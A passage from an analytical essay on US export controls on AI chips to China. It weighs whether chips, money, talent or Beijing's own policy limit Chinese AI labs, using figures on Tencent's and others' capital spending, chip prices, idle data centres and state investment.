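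If everyone obeys the rule, moving to another country would not help much, because the main provision applies wherever the data centre is. Companies could instead try to hide who the customer is. BIS anticipated this, so the rule covers indirect access and requires data centres to investigate whether anyone in China owns or controls their customers. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on the chips they can buy. How well the rule works will depend on enforcement, and the record of enforcement against smuggling is not encouraging.

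Smuggling could replace some of the lost capacity, but there are signs it has become harder. A researcher on the Bloomberg broadcast said it seemed to have peaked between late 2024 and mid-2025, but could not tell whether smugglers were bringing in fewer chips or hiding them better. Prices for restricted chips inside China have risen, which could reflect smaller supply, growing demand or both.

The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made abroad, because foundries and packaging companies now have fewer ways to show that these designers' chips fall outside the controls. This will hinder Chinese companies other than Huawei that hoped to avoid the queue at SMIC by manufacturing in other countries.

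### Beijing's options

Beijing has rejected claims arising from the Nvidia scandal, ABC News reports. Sun said it might retaliate against the rule by restricting rare earths, metals whose processing China dominates, or by imposing sanctions on companies that depend on Chinese suppliers. Sun added that a recent Chinese decision on rare-earth restrictions could be a goodwill gesture, though it was unclear how far President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had discussed the issue. Xi was due to visit the United States in December.

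Beijing could also make up for much of the loss by letting in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Together they have more than half the compute of all the chips that ChinaTalk counted Chinese companies renting abroad. They are older than the best rented chips but still suitable for training.

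## Whether money, talent or Beijing's choices hold Chinese labs back more

Importing the H200s from Hong Kong would help Chinese laboratories only if they had the electricity, people, data and money to use them. Premise 3 of the compute-gap argument is that they have all of these and that chips are what they lack. The premise is easy to defend for electricity and fairly easy for talent and data. It is harder to defend for money, because Chinese companies invest far less than American ones and analysts disagree about why.

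### Electricity, talent and data

China's clearest advantage is electricity. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to the House Select Committee on China, Chan (2026) reports that China added over 540 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity in 2025, about 80 percent of it solar and wind. He also cites a forecast that American data centres will use 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of about 49 GW. Even at a fifth of their rated output, the new Chinese plants would generate twice that. Fortune (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that China will have about 400 GW to spare by 2030, roughly three times the projected demand of all the world's data centres.

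China also has plenty of data-centre capacity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 GW there and 56 GW in the United States. China's capacity is therefore 43 percent of America's, but the chips in China at the end of 2025 had only about an eighth of America's compute. The comparison is rough, because many data centres do ordinary computing rather than AI and published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15. Still, it suggests that China could house and power many more AI chips than it has.

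Talent is harder to measure. Chan says up to half of the researchers represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022 were Chinese. But conference papers are weak evidence of who can manage a very large training run, a skill people learn mostly by doing it. Part of any talent gap may therefore come from the chip gap, as Liang argued to DeepSeek's investors.

Liang described a shortage of expert-written training data, but he expected DeepSeek to solve most of it within a year. Chan reports that Chinese local governments have helped set up laboratories where human operators produce training data for robots.

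### The investment gap

The table compares money with buildings and compute. The revenue figure for the United States covers only OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Input | China | United States | US advantage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure spending, 2026 | $139 billion | about $800 billion | 6 to 1 | Rhodium Group |
| Annualised revenue from AI models | $10.7 billion | about $105 billion | 10 to 1 | Rhodium Group, Epoch AI |
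| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $12.4 billion | $285.9 billion | 23 to 1 | Stanford's AI Index |
| Data-centre capacity, 2026 | 24 GW | 56 GW | 2 to 1 | Everlyn and colleagues |
| Compute, end of 2025 | 1.8 million H100e | 15 million H100e | 8 to 1 | ChinaTalk, Epoch AI |

The private investment row exaggerates the gap because it leaves out much of the money from Chinese state funds. It is also out of date. DeepSeek alone has now raised more than $20 billion, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). Stanford counted less than that in private investment for all of China in 2025.

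McGuire attributes low Chinese investment to the lack of chips, and in December 2025 cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that Chinese spending would stay roughly flat and that American cloud companies' lead would grow from sevenfold to ninefold by 2027. Rhodium Group instead expects Chinese spending to double in 2026 and grow by another 39 percent in 2027. The Goldman Sachs forecast was wrong, but McGuire may still be right that a lack of chips held investment down, since Chinese companies also had more chips to buy in 2026.

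Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium's report, thinks financing will probably matter more than chips in the long run (Stan 2026, *China's AI financing gap*). Chinese AI labs' revenue covers less than 8 percent of the year's infrastructure spending. Price wars keep that revenue low, and Chinese customers pay little for text-based AI. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* finds that video generation is the exception, and that labs increasingly depend on customers abroad for growth. DeepSeek's rationing shows that many people in China want to use AI, but not that they would pay enough to finance a data centre.

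These explanations predict different behaviour.

| Evidence | If chips limit investment | If money limits investment |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Companies fail to spend what they planned | Companies spend what they have and look for more |
| Chip prices in China | Far above American prices | Close to American prices, or lower |
| Response to better chip supply | Spending jumps | Spending hardly changes |
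| Investment relative to cloud revenue | Much lower than in America | About the same as in America |

### Tencent's unspent budget

Tencent is the best test of the first and third predictions because it stayed profitable while its chip supply changed. It raised capital spending from $3.4 billion in 2023 to $10.7 billion in 2024, when it could legally buy H20s. The 2024 total was 12 percent of revenue, and Tencent planned to spend a slightly larger share in 2025, according to RTÉ's *Tencent to boost AI spending in 2025 after beating Q4 estimates*.

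Then the chips became hard to get. In the third quarter of 2025, Tencent's capital spending was about 13 billion yuan, or 7 percent of revenue, although revenue had risen by 15 percent in a year. Dataconomy (2025) reports that executives blamed the limited availability of AI chips. A year later, quarterly capital spending had reached 81.4 billion yuan, according to figures in Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*. That was 39 percent of revenue, and more than Tencent had spent in all of 2024. High equipment prices account for some of the increase, but Rhodium also points to a larger supply of Chinese chips.

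This supports McGuire, with two qualifications. First, Tencent said in 2025 that it had enough chips for its own work but too few to rent to cloud customers. Its president, Martin Lau, said cloud revenue would have grown faster without the shortage, according to DealStreetAsia's *China's Tencent says chip shortage curbs cloud growth despite strong Q3 results*. The shortage therefore cost Tencent income but, by its own account, had not yet held back its models. Second, Washington had allowed H20 sales again by then, while Beijing was discouraging companies from buying them, so American denial was only part of the reason a chip shortage limited Tencent's spending.

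### Prices and cash

Chip prices suggest that chips have been scarcer in China at some times than at others. In 2023 a strategist at a leading Chinese technology company said it had paid 1.5 to 2 times Nvidia's official prices, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained*. But by September 2024, renting Nvidia chips was cheaper in China than in the United States, which is hard to explain if chips were the main shortage. In November 2026 sellers on a Chinese second-hand marketplace were asking nearly $3 million for a server with eight B300s, about eight times the American price.

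Smugglers could hardly ask such high prices unless some buyers had money and no other supplier, though the asking prices may not reflect actual sales and include a charge for legal risk. High prices also turn a shortage of chips into a shortage of money. At eight times the American price, a Chinese company with $1 billion can buy only as much compute as an American company can with $125 million. A lab that says it cannot afford a large model may therefore be describing an effect of the export controls.

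Comparing capital spending with cloud revenue suggests that a lack of chips was not the only thing holding back Chinese investment. Figures from the investment bank Jefferies put Chinese cloud companies' capital spending over four quarters at 111 percent of their cloud revenue, compared with 119 percent for American ones. If chips alone had held back investment, the Chinese percentage should have been much lower. The comparison is an imperfect test, because a company short of chips also has less computing power to rent out, which lowers its revenue as well as its spending. The four-quarter average also combines a period of low spending with the second quarter of 2026, when the Chinese figure jumped to 176 percent.

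That jump used up a lot of cash. Rhodium finds that free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) at Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Free cash flow at America's five largest cloud companies also fell, from $191 billion to $14 billion, but they raised $163 billion from debt in those six months. Chinese companies depend more on bank loans and share sales, and the STAR 50, an index of Chinese technology shares, fell 43 percent between late July and November.

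The order of these events suggests that chips held back the largest companies in 2025, and that money began to as well once supply improved. Chips still mattered in late 2026. Sean (2026) reports in *Alibaba Cloud* that Alibaba's cloud business had just grown by 53 percent, but that its chief executive expected growth to slow to between 30 and 45 percent. The chief executive also said the company's plan for 20 GW of data centres might shrink until its own chips were ready.

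Start-ups have less to spend than these companies, and Chan attributes their lack of compute to both export controls and limited capital. Even Alibaba, he notes, planned to invest only about $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. By contrast, Anthropic raised more than $80 billion in its stock market listing, according to Political Wire's *China's AI Ambitions Are Running Into a Money Problem* (2026).

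### Idle data centres in 2024

The low rental prices of 2024 coincided with reports of empty data centres. ChinaTalk summarises an estimate from the Chinese publication TMTPost that the country's AI data centres supplied 1.7 billion chip-hours in the first half of that year, of which customers used 560 million, or about a third. The total supply equals roughly 390,000 chips running continuously over those six months.

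Some of the unused time was to be expected, because a public cloud service normally keeps its chips busy only 40 to 60 percent of the time. If 50 percent is normal, customers' work required about 1.1 billion chip-hours of capacity, and about a third of the supply was surplus.

Most of the surplus belonged to local governments and companies with no experience in AI, which had bought chips expecting to make money just by owning them. An Lin of Alibaba Cloud distinguished real clusters of 10,000 chips from "fake" ones, with chips scattered across several sites, and "pseudo" ones, with chips in one building that could not work together to train a single model. A developer that needs 10,000 connected chips for two months cannot use 20 separate sites with 500 each.

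Software made the problem worse. Many of the idle centres belonged to state telecoms companies and local governments that had bought Chinese chips. The business magazine Caijing described these chips as usable but not yet good to use. Customers would have had to adapt their programs to run on them, so they could be short of Nvidia chips while Huawei chips nearby stood unused.

Demand had also dropped. Of the 188 models that Chinese regulators had approved by October 2024, only about 10 percent were still being trained, according to a figure ChinaTalk could not trace to its source. Many companies had given up on building their own models, and ordinary use of AI had not yet grown enough to replace the lost demand. Chinese cloud companies expected shortages to return, and some technical experts thought demand might stay low until mid-2025.

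DeepSeek's and Z.ai's rationing in 2026 showed that the shortages had returned. Everlyn and colleagues call it a lazy assumption that Chinese data centres are empty. The 2024 surplus therefore strongly suggests that China wasted chips, but it is poor evidence that Chinese labs have enough of them now.

### If Washington lifted the controls

A rough calculation shows how far money would replace chip supply as the limit if Chinese companies could buy from Nvidia freely. If they spent half of their $139 billion on Nvidia servers at the American price of about $375,000 for eight B300s, they would get about 1.5 million B300s, or 3.7 million H100e. That is more than three times what all Chinese chipmakers were likely to produce in 2026, but only a sixth of Nvidia's output.

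Under the lag formula, tripling a lab's training compute would shorten its lag by about five months. The real gain would be smaller because Chinese companies already rent and smuggle many chips, as well as buying domestic ones. But the calculation holds their budgets fixed, and cheaper chips might attract more investment. It also assumes that Beijing would let the chips in.

The independent AI writer Branwen (2024) is more pessimistic about China in *The State of Chinese AI*. Asked why advanced chips were cheap in Chinese wholesale markets, Branwen mainly blamed weak demand. Branwen accepts that the controls do harm, chiefly by preventing any one company from assembling a huge, well-connected cluster, but argues that removing them would not change the broad picture because few people in China want to take the risk of building such a cluster. Founders may have to repay investors from their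 own savings if a start-up fails, officials may turn against a successful business, and open models leave almost no profit. In Branwen's view, laboratories therefore copy what others have already proved possible and stay about six months behind.

Branwen offered this as an extreme case for the sake of argument and did not hold it too strongly. The essay proposed checking, 18 months later, whether people chose a Chinese model for their hardest tasks because it was clearly the best. As of May 2026 they were not doing so, and the largest data centre was still American. But the controls were in place throughout, so this result fits McGuire's explanation just as well.

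The essay's doubts about ambition have held up less well. Branwen questioned whether Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had the will to build at enormous scale, but in 2026 the three spent so much on data centres that they ran out of free cash. Reluctance to take risks may still hold back new research. Han Lin of The Asia Group said China has exceptional engineers but also needs investors who can absorb failure, and Tencent's Yao Shunyu had made a similar point in January.

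### Where Beijing directs money and chips

Some of the shortages come from Chinese policy. Beijing has kept most of the H200s out. It also responded to the empty data centres of 2024 by refusing energy quotas for new ones, though it could exempt those that used Huawei chips in one of eight approved regions. Feng (2026) reports in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* that ByteDance raised its 2026 investment plan by at least 25 percent and gave Chinese chips a larger share, partly to comply with Beijing's wishes.

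The state also has a lot of money to invest. Goldman Sachs reports that Beijing plans to spend 2 trillion yuan on computing networks between 2026 and 2030, an average of 400 billion a year, and argues that comparing company budgets makes China look further behind than it is. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes funding arriving faster than the AI industry can absorb it. This seems compatible with the complaints about scarce capital because the money goes to different places. Rhodium expects state investment to keep favouring chips over the laboratories that build leading models, and Chan names robotics as a key target of a new $138 billion national venture fund.

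Beijing could move more of this money to laboratories if it thought they needed it, but it could not do the same with advanced chips, because neither Huawei nor SMIC can make enough at any price.

### Binding and decisive

A shortage of chips can hold Chinese labs back now without deciding which country leads. More chips would help them only until they ran short of something else. In the calculation above, Chinese companies would run out of money after buying about a sixth of Nvidia's output.

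Supporters of chip denial can argue that chips are the one input China cannot get by paying more. DeepSeek raised over $20 billion within a year, and China can build power stations faster than anyone, but China cannot buy an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine at any price. A delay of a few months would also matter a lot if AI systems soon begin to speed up their own development. This is the best case for calling the controls decisive, and it depends on that speed-up starting before China's chip supply improves.

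Chan's testimony makes the best case against treating compute as decisive. He agrees that America would have the decisive advantage if all that mattered were compute and a race to AGI. But he thinks Chinese policymakers are trying to win other races, in efficient models, in adoption and in putting AI into machines. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and the Chinese company Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Fortune similarly describes China's aim as industrialising the use of AI.

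These examples show activity more than success. Downloads are free, a robot count does not measure useful work, and Chan himself ranks Google's Waymo and Tesla as the leaders in self-driving cars. Widespread adoption also needs chips, but fewer of the ones Washington withholds. Lau says Chinese suppliers can fully support inference for Tencent's efficient models, though he expects the restrictions to delay training. If he is right, the controls hinder frontier training much more than everyday use of AI.

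Chan concludes that the controls slow China in the near term but are unlikely to stop it, and that America should put most of its effort into its own electricity supply, open models and computing power for public research. Asia Society adds that Chinese companies are now so used to adapting that further tightening achieves less. The November rule on overseas data centres tests that claim, since Tencent and Alibaba both expected it to hurt.

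Wright's view that money will matter more in the long run is compatible with McGuire's view that chips matter more now. Liang expected Chinese chip production to remain a bottleneck through 2028. As production grows, the companies that buy the chips will need revenue or state support to pay for them, and American controls will have less influence over how much compute they can add.
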